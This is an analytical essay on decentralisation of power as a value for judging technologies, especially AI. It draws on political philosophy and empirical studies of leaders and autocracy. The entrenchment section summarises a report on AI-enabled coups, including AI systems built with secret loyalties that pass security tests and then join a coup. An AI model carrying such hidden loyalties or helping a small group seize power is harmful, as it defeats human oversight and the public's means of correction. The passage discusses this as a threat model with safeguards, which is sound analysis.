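# Decentralisation of power as a value: how to judge technologies that concentrate or spread control

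## The idea that power should be spread, and what the words mean

Decentralisation of power, as a value, is the view that people are better off when many independent people or organisations hold power than when a few do. Its supporters apply it to governments, companies and, increasingly, technologies. They welcome an invention that lets more people act on their own, and distrust one that makes everybody depend on a single operator. These supporters, who agree on little else, include free-market liberals, anarchists, admirers of the United States constitution, and many of the programmers who build blockchains (shared ledgers that many computers keep synchronised without a central operator). Much of the argument about artificial intelligence now draws on this view too, because a handful of companies control the processing capacity, the data and the leading models, as Chalmers observes in *When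 Decentralization Fails* (2026).

### Three versions of the claim

"Power should be spread" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

Someone may think that spreading power is good in itself. They would have to show that, of two societies equally free, safe and prosperous, the one with more widely spread power is better for that reason alone. Real life rarely offers this comparison, because other things change when power moves. The closest test is a case where spreading power does plain harm. In the talk *Decentralization and its Discontents*, Sarah Friend told a conference of Ethereum developers that communities like theirs often treat decentralisation as a moral good in itself, and asked how far anyone had validated that. One of her examples is the white-supremacist site Stormfront. Companies in the internet's ordinary naming system blacklisted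 it, while censorship-resistant networks can end up hosting material that their own maintainers find repugnant. Someone who thinks spreading power is good in itself can dislike that outcome, but they have to accept that it is good in one respect, even if the harm outweighs it. Many people who call decentralisation a good in itself would probably be reluctant to accept that.

The instrumental claim is that spreading power is good as a means to some other end. Its defender has to name that end, such as liberty or better decisions, explain how spreading a particular power serves it, and show that spreading serves it better than alternatives such as a strong regulator. This claim is easier to support than the intrinsic claim, but also easier to refute, because it fails wherever concentrating power serves the end better.

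The presumption for decentralisation puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to concentrate power, and doubt counts against them. It allows a good deal of concentration, provided that somebody has made the case. Its defender must show that wrongly agreeing to concentrate power tends to do more harm than wrongly refusing. The strength of the presumption depends on how much more. Suppose that a concentration of power would bring a gain G if used well and a loss L if abused, and that the probability of abuse is p. Concentrating is worth it only if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, so p must be below G/(G + L). If the loss would be nine times the gain, the proposer has to be more than 90 per cent sure that no abuse will follow. If loss and gain are equal, the proposer only has to think abuse less likely than not, and hardly any presumption is left. Because a presumption that no evidence could rebut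 would be a ban, the defender must also say what would count as a good enough reason to concentrate power.

### Power, control and centralisation

Lukes (2012) defines power in the most general sense as the capacity to bring about or prevent significant effects. A capacity can exist without anyone using it, so a company that could cut off a customer has that power even if it never does so.

"Power to" is the ability to get things done oneself, and "power over" is the ability to make others do or accept something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) gives the classic definitions. Thomas Hobbes took a person's power to be the present means to some future good, while the sociologist Max Weber took it to be the probability of carrying out one's own will despite resistance. Theorists disagree about how the two are related. Lukes came to treat "power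 over" as one kind of "power to", the capacity to impose one's will, whereas the political theorist Hanna Pitkin thought them different concepts. Pansardi, in *Power to and power over* (2012), argues that they are two aspects of the same social facts. Judging a technology doesn't require settling this, but it does require keeping track of both, since one product can raise both at once. A small firm that rents an AI system to draft contracts gains power to do work it couldn't do before. The company that rents the system out gains power over the firm, whose business now stops if it loses access.

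Power over others can also be hard to see. In the 1950s and early 1960s, the political scientist Robert Dahl studied who got their way in New Haven, Connecticut. He found that different groups prevailed on different issues and concluded that the city had no ruling elite. His critics Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied, as Lukes recounts, that he had counted only open disputes, and that deciding which grievances get a hearing is itself a form of power. So a city that looks pluralist from its votes could still look oligarchic to someone studying how its agenda is set. The philosopher Iris Marion Young held that people in modern industrial societies live under domination and oppression even though power is widely dispersed. If she is right, counting who holds power is never enough for a full assessment.

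Control over a technology is narrower than power. It is the ability to decide how people use the technology, who may change it, what it costs, who watches its users, and who can switch it off. Different parties can hold different parts of this control.

Centralisation moves a stated power to fewer independent people or organisations, and decentralisation moves it to more. Five suppliers who answer to one owner count as one, because they are not independent. The power has to be stated because nobody can check the claim "this system is decentralised" without knowing which power it refers to. Tocqueville was already complaining in *Democracy in America* (1835) that people used the word "centralization" every day without any precise meaning.

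His own example is the local school. In the New England that he visited, the State required every town to have a school, but the town's electors met to choose the site and vote the money, and the town then built, paid for and supervised the school. Taxes worked in the same way, with the State voting them and the town collecting them, whereas in France, he noted, the State's collector gathered even the local taxes. Such a school system is centralised in one respect, because the State decides whether there will be schools, and decentralised in another, because each town meeting decides where they stand and how they run.

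### What the main defenders hold

The older writers whom defenders of spread power often cite mostly held the instrumental claim. Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that constant experience shows anyone with power is apt to abuse it and to push it as far as it will go. His remedy was to arrange government so that power checks power, with different bodies to make the laws, carry them out and judge disputes. He valued this arrangement because it produced political liberty, which he defined as the peace of mind of people who believe themselves safe. Such liberty requires a government under which "one man need not be afraid of another".

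In *The Federalist 51* (1788), one of the newspaper essays that argued for the new American constitution, James Madison asked what would make such a division last, since external safeguards had proved inadequate. He considered the separation of powers an essential means of preserving liberty. He argued that members of each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others, and should not depend on them for their pay. Above all, the people in each office need both the legal means and a personal motive to resist encroachment: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Federalism adds a further safeguard, because the states and the national government check each other while each also checks itself. Madison still wanted an effective government, which he wrote must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself. He also thought that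 the executive might need strengthening against the legislature.

Tocqueville distinguished centralised government from centralised administration. On matters common to the whole nation, such as general laws and foreign relations, he wanted centralised government, and could not conceive of a secure or prosperous country without it. He opposed central administration of local matters because he thought it drained public spirit, since people who never run their own affairs stop caring about them. He also expected power to tend towards the centre, because he thought equality gives people a taste for a single, uniform and strong government.

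The Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI*, a recent version of the case, combines this point about habit with arguments about knowledge from the economist Friedrich Hayek and the philosopher John Stuart Mill. Hayek argued that no central planner can collect all useful knowledge, because it is scattered among people who often cannot put it into words. Mill argued that open challenge exposes errors that an authority would protect. The essay values decentralisation as a means to knowledge and personal autonomy. Its claim that decentralised systems "consistently outperform" central ones is much stronger than its evidence supports, since that evidence comes mostly from markets and science. The essay also makes an exception for courts and other institutions that maintain the common rules.

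The best-known statement of the presumption is in a private letter of 5 April 1887, in which the historian Lord Acton told Mandell Creighton, who had published a history of the papacy, that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely". The sentences just before it are more relevant here. Creighton wanted historians to presume that popes and kings had done no wrong. Acton answered, in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, that any presumption ran the other way, "against holders of power, increasing as the power increases". He meant this as a rule for judging dead rulers, because he thought historians must hold to account people whom the law never reached. He was not discussing how to design an institution or whether to permit a technology. Applying his rule to those questions is reasonable if power corrupts the living as it did the dead. But deciding how strong the presumption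 should be requires an estimate of how often power is abused, and Acton gave only striking examples, such as Elizabeth I asking a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots. Nor did he value spreading power for its own sake. According to a profile in the Virginia Quarterly Review, he considered liberty the highest political end.

So the tradition argues for spreading power because of its effects, and the presumption in favour of spreading it is best read as a working rule based on that argument. Support for the claim that spreading power is good in itself comes mostly from enthusiasm.

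### Returning power to communities, or denying it to everyone

People who agree that power corrupts can still disagree about how it should be distributed. Chalmers distinguishes an anarchist tradition from a very different liberal one.

The anarchists Pierre-Joseph Proudhon and Peter Kropotkin argued against nineteenth-century Marxists that concentrated power always reproduces itself. They thought workers who seized the state would produce a new ruling class of officials, and wanted power returned to self-governing communities instead. In the twentieth century, the American theorist Murray Bookchin turned this into a programme. Citizens' assemblies in each municipality would decide by direct debate and majority vote, and would oversee the administration and economic life. They would federate for wider tasks, but final authority would stay local. Chalmers sees the same programme in present-day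 groups such as the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which want authority over AI to move to the communities it affects.

Chalmers places Tocqueville, the American federalists and the political economist Elinor Ostrom in the liberal tradition. This tradition aims instead to prevent any single body, whether a state, company or community, from having authority over the whole of any domain of life. People belong to many associations at once, each with limited powers, and can appeal from one to another. In one of Ostrom's examples, from eastern Spain, farmers' associations share out the water within each canal, and a separate tribunal in Valencia settles disputes between them.

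Anarchists and liberals would judge Bookchin's assembly very differently. An anarchist sees a town that has regained power over its own land, work and administration, while a liberal sees residents with no other body to appeal to when one assembly decides nearly everything. Madison had already argued the liberal's point in 1788, when he wrote that the smaller a society is, the more easily a majority with a common interest can form and oppress the rest. He predicted that Rhode Island would prove this if left to itself. But Montesquieu thought that citizens of a small republic see the public interest more clearly and are closer to it, and that large republics decay from within. He recommended a confederation of small republics, because a small republic on its own falls to foreign armies.

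Chalmers adds practical objections. Where people live no longer determines who "the community" is, and those who attend participatory meetings tend to be activists, academics and professionals. These objections are fair, though he writes as a partisan of the liberal side and leaves out the anarchists' replies. Medical licensing bodies, insurers and procurement officers can all refuse AI tools that fail their standards, which can make AI companies accountable to several institutions. This liberal remedy changes how people use AI but not who produces it, and Chalmers makes an important concession to the anarchists by accepting that a few laboratories would still control the most powerful models.

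### Buterin's "Balance of power"

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, gives a current statement of the value in his essay "Balance of power" (December 2025). He begins from fears of big business, big government and the mob. The fear of the mob is unusual because a mob's power is already spread, if measured only by the number of people who hold it. A mob is frightening because its many members act as one, which was also Madison's worry about majorities. Someone who holds all three fears has to reject some familiar remedies, such as giving the state unlimited power to control companies, or giving an angry public unlimited power to control the state.

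Buterin's rule for people who build things is that they may be impactful but not hegemonic, so they may change the world a great deal as long as they don't put themselves in a position to dominate it. In the terms above, the rule allows a lot of "power to" but strictly limits "power over". It applies to Buterin too, since Ethereum had a market value of about $450 billion when Wiblin interviewed him. The rule has no threshold, though. A very successful product can gradually become one that nobody can refuse, and its maker is badly placed to notice when that happens. Buterin also proposes ways to force technology and know-how to spread, so he is evidently not relying on the maker's conscience alone.

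### Chips, clouds and weights

The dispute over AI turns on a few technical objects.

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Training and running an AI model consist mostly of such calculations. Developers of the largest models link many thousands of these chips together. The processing capacity the chips supply is called compute.

A cloud provider is a company that owns data centres full of computers and rents out their use over the internet. The customer doesn't have to buy or maintain the machines, but the provider sets the price and terms and can suspend the customer's account.

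Model weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside an AI model, often many billions, that training adjusts until the model performs well. They hold most of the value that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the software to load them and enough compute can run the model.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The training data and full training method may well stay secret. The developer of a closed model, or its partners, keep the weights and run the model on their own computers, to which users send requests. The developer can therefore withdraw access to a closed model, but not to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

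### The order of the steps

Judging a technology against the value of decentralised power takes six steps. Their order matters because someone who starts by measuring concentration may measure a power that harms nobody. The same steps apply to chip supply, dependence on cloud services and the release of open weights.

1. Decide what harm the concentrated power would do, and to whom.
2. Check what people would lose if that power were spread.
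3. Count who can act alone, and who can block the action of others.
4. Find where control sits, and measure how concentrated it is.
5. Predict whether control will stay spread or drift back into a few hands.
6. Choose an arrangement, from the many that lie between one controller and none.

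## Decide what harm concentrated power would do

Concentrated power can do at least five kinds of harm. The people who hold it may abuse it. They may dominate others even if they never abuse it. They may not know enough to use it well, they may make large mistakes that nobody else's judgement offsets, and they may remove the means others have of correcting them. The first step in judging a technology is to identify which of these harms it makes more likely, because a remedy for one may not fix another. Replacing a greedy monopolist with a public-spirited one might end the abuse, for example, but the new owner could still make a ruinous mistake.

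### Abuse

Acton's suspicion of people in power can be put as a short argument:

1. Power over others corrupts the people who hold it, or attracts people who are already corruptible.
2. Corrupt people do more harm when they have more power.
3. So concentrating power makes serious abuse more likely.

We can rarely tell from history whether power corrupts people or merely attracts the corruptible. A ruler who is cruel in office may have been cruel before, and sought office for that reason. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues separated the two possibilities by appointing leaders at random.

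In one experiment, 162 business students in Switzerland each acted as a leader, deciding once how to divide real money between themselves and their followers, other students in the room who had no say. By default, the leader earned slightly more than a follower. A leader could instead choose a generous option, or a selfish one that gave the leader 50 extra points but cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders had one follower and others had three, and some could also choose a very selfish option that gave them 150 extra points and cost the followers 180 in total. The researchers estimated that a leader with one follower and no very selfish option had a 39 per cent chance of choosing selfishly. Having either three followers or the very selfish option raised this to about 60 per cent, and having both raised it to 78 per cent.

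The second experiment tested whether people would break a rule they had endorsed. Before appointing leaders, the researchers asked participants what a responsible leader would choose, and only about 3 per cent picked the selfish option. After all 168 leaders had played five rounds with one follower each, 72 of them, chosen at random, received two more followers. Five rounds later, those 72 were also given the very selfish option. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness, 81 per cent of those who gained power acted selfishly at least once in the last ten rounds, compared with 53 per cent of those whose power stayed the same. Leaders who scored higher for honesty on a personality test were less selfish at first, but Bendahan and colleagues found no evidence that honesty protected them from the effect of extra power. The effect was stronger in leaders with high testosterone, which Mead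 et al. (2018) cite as a reason to think that only some people misuse power.

The leaders with more power may simply have had a stronger incentive to be selfish, without any change in their character. Taking 60 points from a single follower left that person badly off, but with three followers each lost only 20. The very selfish option tripled the leader's gain. The difference in incentives hardly affects Acton's argument, since real power also brings larger gains and lets its holder spread the losses over more people. A more serious limit is that the followers could not object, leave or find out which leader had cheated them, so the results are evidence about power without accountability.

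A critic can accept these findings and conclude that power needs accountability, which might not require spreading it. We could choose better people and punish those who misbehave. The finding on honesty counts against relying on better people. Punishment requires someone who can impose it on the power holder, and who therefore has a power the holder does not control. So accountability already involves some spreading of power, at least of the power to block or punish.

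A harder objection to answer is that spreading power also puts it into more hands that might abuse it. In the experiment, one leader with three followers, and without the very selfish option, takes 60 points with a probability of 61 per cent, so the followers lose about 37 points on average. If each follower has a separate leader, each leader takes 60 points with a probability of 39 per cent, so the followers lose an average of about 70 points between them. Concentration does more harm overall only if it allows abuses larger than the small ones combined. Defenders of spread power reply that it usually does. A hundred town police forces can each bully their own residents, but none of them can cancel a national election. I think the reply is right about governments, but someone who makes it about a technology has to say what the larger abuse would be.

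There is much less evidence on whether power attracts corruptible people. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) quotes Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, describing "a certain randomness to how a few people end up leading these companies". He also said he was uncomfortable that power was concentrating "almost overnight, almost by accident". If he is right, the leaders of AI companies need not be unusually hungry for power, but nobody chose them for their trustworthiness either.

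### Domination

The argument from domination doesn't depend on anyone behaving badly. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), revived an idea of liberty that goes back to ancient Rome, where the opposite of a free person was a slave. Imagine a slave whose master happens to be kindly and never interferes with anything the slave wants to do. Pettit holds that the slave is still unfree, because he acts only by the master's leave. The master could change his mind tomorrow, and the slave has no say in whether he does. The general argument is:

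1. Anyone who could interfere in your choices at will dominates you, whether or not they interfere.
2. To be dominated is to be unfree, which is a harm in itself.
3. Concentrated power puts many people at the mercy of whoever holds it.
4. So concentrated power harms those people even if its holder is kind.

A firm that depends on a single AI supplier, which is free to close the firm's account for any reason, is in a mild version of the slave's position. Even if the supplier has never closed anybody's account, the firm's managers will probably hesitate to criticise it in public.

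Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the rival view that freedom is the absence of interference, object that only the probability of interference matters. Kramer imagines a giant, stronger and cleverer than all his neighbours, who could rule them but loathes the idea and goes to live alone in a cave. If there is no chance that he will take over, it is hard to say what his neighbours have lost. Where interference is likely, Carter and Kramer's view already explains the loss. A slave who must flatter his master to stay safe, for example, is not free to do as he likes without flattering him.

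Pettit replies that this makes freedom too easy to get. If freedom depends only on how likely the master is to interfere, then a slave could make himself freer by becoming a better flatterer, which seems absurd. Carter and Kramer can answer that flattery trades some options for others, since the slave gives up everything he could have done without flattering. They can therefore agree with Pettit about almost every real master and disagree with him mainly about the giant.

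An evaluator will seldom meet such a giant, because companies and governments change hands. A founder who would never exploit her customers may sell the company to someone who would. Even on Carter and Kramer's view, the relevant measure is the probability of interference over the whole time people will depend on the technology, and nobody can estimate that from the present owner's character. But if somebody could show that this probability was tiny, I think most of the complaint would disappear.

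Thomas Simpson argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that protecting people from powerful individuals takes a body of citizens strong enough to overpower those individuals. If enough of these citizens joined together, they could overpower anybody else too. So if domination only requires that others could interfere at will, everybody is always dominated by some possible coalition of neighbours, and no constitution can prevent it. Judging arrangements by whether they prevent domination in this sense gives no reason to prefer one over another, because they all fail.

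The usual reply is that only agents can dominate, and a possible coalition has no will of its own until its members find each other, agree on a plan and trust each other to carry it out. Any of them can refuse. This reply works, but if a coalition is less threatening because it is difficult to organise, then domination comes in degrees, depending on how many people must agree and how easily they can. An evaluator can assess both. Three suppliers that could cut off a customer only by acting together dominate the customer less than a single supplier that could do it alone, unless the three already make their decisions together.

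Spreading power reduces domination when it gives the weaker party some control over the stronger, such as enforceable rights, somebody independent to appeal to, or a practical way to leave. Adding more power holders does not help if the weaker party gains no such control, as when a slave has several masters instead of one.

### Knowledge

Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is about competence. Good economic decisions depend on facts about particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which ship has spare room, and these facts change too quickly for anyone to report them all to a central office. So a central planner will decide worse than the people on the spot, provided those people have some way of taking account of each other's needs.

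Prices can coordinate people without a central planner. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because a mine closes or somebody discovers a valuable new use for it. The price rises, and thousands of users switch to substitutes or use less, though hardly any of them need to know what happened. A planner would have to discover the cause and then work out which users could most easily do without tin.

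Ronald Coase had already described a large exception in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Inside a company, people don't usually bargain over each task. A worker changes departments because a manager tells him to. Coase explained that finding out prices and negotiating contracts is costly, and that a company can save these costs by planning. It will grow until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as making it in the market. The survival of large companies shows that dispersed knowledge doesn't always make central planning fail.

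Hayek's defenders can reply that a company plans under conditions a sole planner lacks. It buys materials at prices it did not set, so it knows roughly what they are worth to others. Its accounts show whether its plans lose money, and if they do, its customers can go to a rival that plans better. This reply preserves Hayek's argument against a single planner for a whole economy, but it doesn't support a general preference for smaller units. The Cosmos Institute goes too far in calling central planning "epistemologically impossible" for any authority, human or AI. In Coase's account, the right amount of planning varies by activity. The developer of a large AI model probably has to coordinate the training centrally, while how a school or a farm should use the finished model depends much more on what teachers and farmers know.

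The same essay claims that Soviet bread lines would have remained even if the planners had had supercomputers, because people cannot write down much of what they know. That is a guess, and cheaper sensors and better models may well make more local knowledge available to a central office. But they will do less to change people's reasons for hiding what they know. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) describes what the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. Subordinates who fear reprisal censor themselves, so the ruler never receives the information he needs to survive. A planner powerful enough to punish people for bringing bad news may therefore be worse informed than a weaker one with the same computers.

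### Error

Even well-informed, well-meaning people make mistakes. When many people decide independently, some err in one direction and some in the other, so their mistakes partly cancel, but nothing offsets the mistakes of one person who decides for everybody. Concentrated power therefore makes very bad outcomes more likely, even if the average outcome is no worse.

Suppose that each decider's error has a standard deviation of σ, which measures its typical size. If n deciders have equal influence and err independently, their average error has a standard deviation of only σ/√n. Nine deciders whose typical error is 3 points would have a joint error of 1 point. But people who read the same newspapers, or ask the same AI model, tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, the variance of the average is

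σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n],

which never falls below ρσ² however many deciders there are. With a correlation of 0.5, the nine deciders have a joint error of about 2.2 points, so most of the benefit has gone. The number of deciders therefore matters less than how independent they are.

One objection to sharing power is that averaging many people's judgments removes the best decisions along with the worst. An exceptional leader with few constraints might achieve what no committee would. Admirers of "growth-friendly dictators" make this case for Deng Xiaoping in China, while the economist Dani Rodrik has called autocracy a "risky gamble". To settle this, we would need to know whether unconstrained leaders produce more variable results, and whether anyone can tell the good leaders from the bad.

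*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) measured how much economic growth varies with the leader. Simply comparing growth under different leaders is misleading, because a slump can bring a leader down. Jones and Olken therefore studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident between 1945 and 2000, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death. The variance of these changes was 31 per cent larger than the countries' ordinary ups and downs would produce if leaders made no difference. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

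The effect came from autocracies, where the corresponding figure was 2.1 points. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. Among autocrats, Jones and Olken found a strong effect in regimes without political parties and none in regimes with them. Leaders also mattered much more where there was no legislature. In China, one of the most dramatic cases, growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 per cent afterwards.

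On average, growth neither rose nor fell when a leader died. This is roughly what the argument from error predicts, because autocrats' results varied more without being clearly worse. It fits Acton's view less well. If power steadily corrupted rulers, growth might be expected to recover most after the deaths of those who had ruled longest, but the length of a leader's rule did not predict the change. Growth is, however, a crude measure of corruption. The lack of a detectable effect for democratic leaders also doesn't prove that they never matter. With two other classifications of regimes, one of the two statistical tests did find some effect in the period immediately after their deaths.

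Growth records are a poor way to identify good autocrats. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate how much each national leader since 1950 had contributed to growth. Of the 650 who served for at least three years and had complete growth data, only about 45 had a contribution distinguishable from zero. Growth varies widely for reasons unrelated to leaders. In the paper's simulations, luck moves a country's growth by around 5 percentage points in a typical year. Over a five-year term it still moves the average by about 2.2 points, which is more than the 1.5 points that separate a good leader from an ordinary one. Judging leaders by average growth during their time in office was less accurate than assuming that they were all equally good.

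The few leaders who stood out were often surprises. The best was Seretse Khama of Botswana, who is well known, but the clearest negative contribution came from Raoul Cédras, a largely forgotten general whose coup brought crippling sanctions on Haiti. Autocrats varied more in underlying quality than democratic leaders, as Jones and Olken had found, but growth in autocracies was also noisier, so autocrats were not over-represented among the leaders who stood out. Easterly and Pennings concluded in the 2025 published version of their paper that autocrats were "not much more likely" to be identifiable than democratic leaders.

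These doubts undermine the case for concentrating power in someone with a good record, since a few years of good growth prove very little. They are also a reason not to read too much into a single case like Mao's. They are still consistent with the claim that leaders differ, and Easterly and Pennings assume a spread of leader quality much like the one Jones and Olken found.

Blattman and his co-authors ask whether autocracy itself causes the damage, or only what they call personalist autocracy, in which one person or a small elite holds power. Their examples include Mobutu Sese Seko's Zaire and Saddam Hussein's Iraq. In an institutionalised autocracy, such as Singapore under the People's Action Party, a party or another organisation limits what the ruler can do. From 1961 to 2010, growth averaged 2.4 per cent a year in democracies, 2.31 per cent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 per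 cent in personalist ones. The personalist autocracies grew roughly one point a year more slowly than the others, and an extra point of growth every year for fifty years makes a country 64 per cent richer than it would otherwise be.

Countries differ in other ways, so these averages don't isolate the effect of personal rule. Blattman and colleagues therefore also compare each country with itself over time, allowing for worldwide shocks and for its income in the four preceding years, since regimes often change during a slump. Autocracy as a whole did statistically significant economic harm under five of the eight classifications they tried. Whenever harm appeared, it was concentrated in personalist regimes, and institutionalised autocracies did about as well as democracies. They trace the harm to some combination of low private investment, poor public services and conflict.

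The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, notes in its summary that whether a personalist penalty appears depends on how personalism is measured. The results can also be read as causal only if the model accounts for everything about past income that might lead a regime to change. Still, *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, which uses data on more than 180 political units going back to 1789, also reports higher growth under single-party autocracies than under personalist regimes and monarchies.

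A step away from one-person rule does not always make a country richer. In *The Political U*, Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026) compare democracies, autocracies and the hybrid regimes that fall between them, using data on about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024. They find that income per person is about 20 per cent lower in hybrid regimes than in either democracies or autocracies, and that the gap is not just a temporary effect of changing regime. Hybrid regimes are a mixed group, and their problem may not be how widely they spread power. But the result shows that a halfway arrangement can be worse than either alternative.

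All of this evidence concerns countries, so it applies to companies or technologies only by analogy. The autocracies that avoided the worst results had a party or legislature that could restrain the ruler, though they did not share power widely. This suggests that a fairly modest remedy, a second body able to object, may remove much of the danger.

### Entrenchment

Abuse and error do limited damage if somebody can put a stop to them. The argument from entrenchment is about cases in which nobody can:

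1. Anyone with great power will sometimes misuse it.
2. Other people can usually correct this in the end, by voting, suing, striking, disobeying or outliving the person responsible.
3. Someone with enough power can remove these means of correction.
4. So misuse of highly concentrated power may be permanent.

Mistakes do more damage when they are harder to correct. If people have a 10 per cent chance of correcting a mistake in any given year, it will last ten years on average. If the chance falls to 1 per cent, the average rises to a hundred years, and a mistake that does the same damage each year will do ten times as much in total.

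Tyrannies have ended before, which seems somewhat reassuring. Rulers die, as Mao did. They also depend on soldiers to obey orders, officials to run the country and workers to turn up, and any of these people can refuse. The coup that hardliners attempted in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this check. Until now, anyone trying to seize a country has needed the cooperation of many people. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a very small group could manage without it, even in an established democracy. The report describes three ways in which this might happen:

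- A head of state or military commander replaces human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him personally, so nobody is left who might refuse an illegal order.
- The leaders of an AI company build secret loyalties into their systems. Military robots might pass every security test, for example, and then take part in a coup after the army has deployed them.
- A few people inside an AI project or a government get exclusive use of systems that far outperform humans at strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design. They use this advantage to gather more power until they can take over.

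Someone who got ahead in this way might then pull further ahead. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Buterin pointed out that this depends on how AI improves. If every developer's capability doubles in the same time, a developer with a 10 per cent lead keeps a 10 per cent lead. But more capable AI might also speed up its own improvement, so that a developer's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability. In that case, if one developer starts at 1.1 and its rival at 1, the leader will have reached 110 by the time the rival reaches 10, making it eleven times as capable. In Buterin's worst case, a discovery produces a sudden leap, and whoever makes it also makes all the later discoveries before anyone else.

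Sceptics can fairly say that the plotters in these scenarios need a lot to go right. The AI systems would have to be good enough to replace nearly everyone whose refusal matters, and they would have to obey. Anyone else with comparable systems would have to be unable to resist. Automation on this scale would also take time, during which legislators, officers and the company's own engineers might notice and object. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe something that has not happened, so their case rests on reasoning about incentives and capabilities.

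They can reply that the probability doesn't have to be high. On the test for the presumption, concentrating power is worthwhile only if the probability of abuse is below G/(G + L). If a permanent seizure of power would be 99 times as bad as the gain is good, a probability of 1 per cent is too high. I think this is a persuasive reason for precautions, but a weaker reason to spread a technology as widely as possible, because spreading it can also be irreversible. Nobody can recall an AI model once people have downloaded it. Buterin fears that a single all-powerful organisation would become "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape", but he also takes seriously the fear that AI outside anyone's control would kill everyone.

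The report's remedies are more limited than general release. It recommends that AI companies enforce rules against misuse, have their systems audited for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. It also suggests that governments buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier. These measures are meant to ensure that anyone who tried to seize power would still need the cooperation of people who could refuse.

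### Naming the harm in a particular case

Several of these harms can be present at once. Suppose every hospital in a country keeps its records with one company. If the company raises its prices because the hospitals cannot switch to another provider, that is abuse. If it leaves prices alone but could raise them whenever it liked, the hospitals are still dominated. If it imposes one way of organising records that suits city hospitals but hampers rural clinics, the problem is knowledge. If one faulty update shuts down every hospital at once, the problem is error. If the company could use its control of the records to keep out competitors or defeat attempts to regulate it, the problem is entrenchment.

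| Harm | What would show that it is present | What kind of spreading would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse | The holder can profit by hurting people who depend on it, and nobody can stop or punish it. | Give an independent body the power to investigate, block and punish. |
| Domination | The holder can interfere at will, and the people affected have no say and no practical way to leave. | Give those people enforceable rights, an independent appeal or a usable alternative. |
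| Knowledge | Good decisions depend on local facts that the centre cannot collect, or that people are afraid to report. | Let the people who know the facts decide, under common rules where they need to coordinate. |
| Error | One decision affects everybody, and nobody independent can correct it before it takes effect. | Use several deciders who think independently, or require a second body's consent. |
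| Entrenchment | The holder can disable elections, courts, competitors or the people whose cooperation it needs. | Keep the means of removing the holder, and the people who carry out its orders, outside its control. |

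## Check what would be lost by spreading power

Showing that concentrated power does harm is not enough to justify spreading it, because spreading it has drawbacks too. The new holders may quarrel, ignore outsiders, oppress their neighbours or fall under the control of a local elite. For a given technology, some of these problems will be trivial and others decisive, so the second step is to find out which ones a proposal would cause.

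### Quarrels between power holders

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, as the English civil wars were ending. He blamed the wars partly on the belief that the king, the Lords and the Commons each held a share of power. He thought the main powers of government were useless apart, because a ruler needs soldiers to enforce his judgments and money to pay the soldiers. If different people hold these powers, he argued, each can disable the others, and when they disagree, nobody has the authority to settle the matter, so they fight. Hobbes distrusted independent bodies inside the state for the same reason, and Chalmers recalls that Hobbes compared corporations to worms in a man's entrails.

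Many peaceful countries have since divided the powers that Hobbes thought inseparable. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, report that governments below the national level took 55 per cent of tax revenue in Canada in 2019, and 53 per cent in Switzerland. Hobbes underestimated people's ability to agree in advance on a way to settle disputes, such as a court or an election, without giving one ruler all the powers. John Locke argued that submitting to an absolute ruler for protection from other people is like escaping from foxes by submitting to a lion. But an agreed procedure works only while the losers accept its results. The United States had such a procedure and still fought a civil war from 1861 over slavery and the right of states to leave.

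Anyone who proposes to spread control of a technology should therefore say how the new holders will settle their disagreements. Chalmers raises this problem with plans for AI systems that communities would own and federate. Somebody would have to pay for the computers, set the standards that let the systems work together, and rule on disputes about data. He doubts that communities could do this by voluntary agreement, because they lack the money, technical capacity and legal authority. He also thinks that a world of small, specialised models might lack public goods that only larger ones can produce, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

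Defenders of decentralisation can answer that small units can pool the tasks that need scale and keep the rest. France now requires each town to join a shared body that provides services such as water and waste collection, though the towns choose their partners. According to a study that Agrawal and colleagues cite, these bodies raised the average local tax bill by 35 per cent. Some of that money may have bought better services, but the savings from pooling evidently did not cover the cost of an extra layer of government.

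### Effects on outsiders

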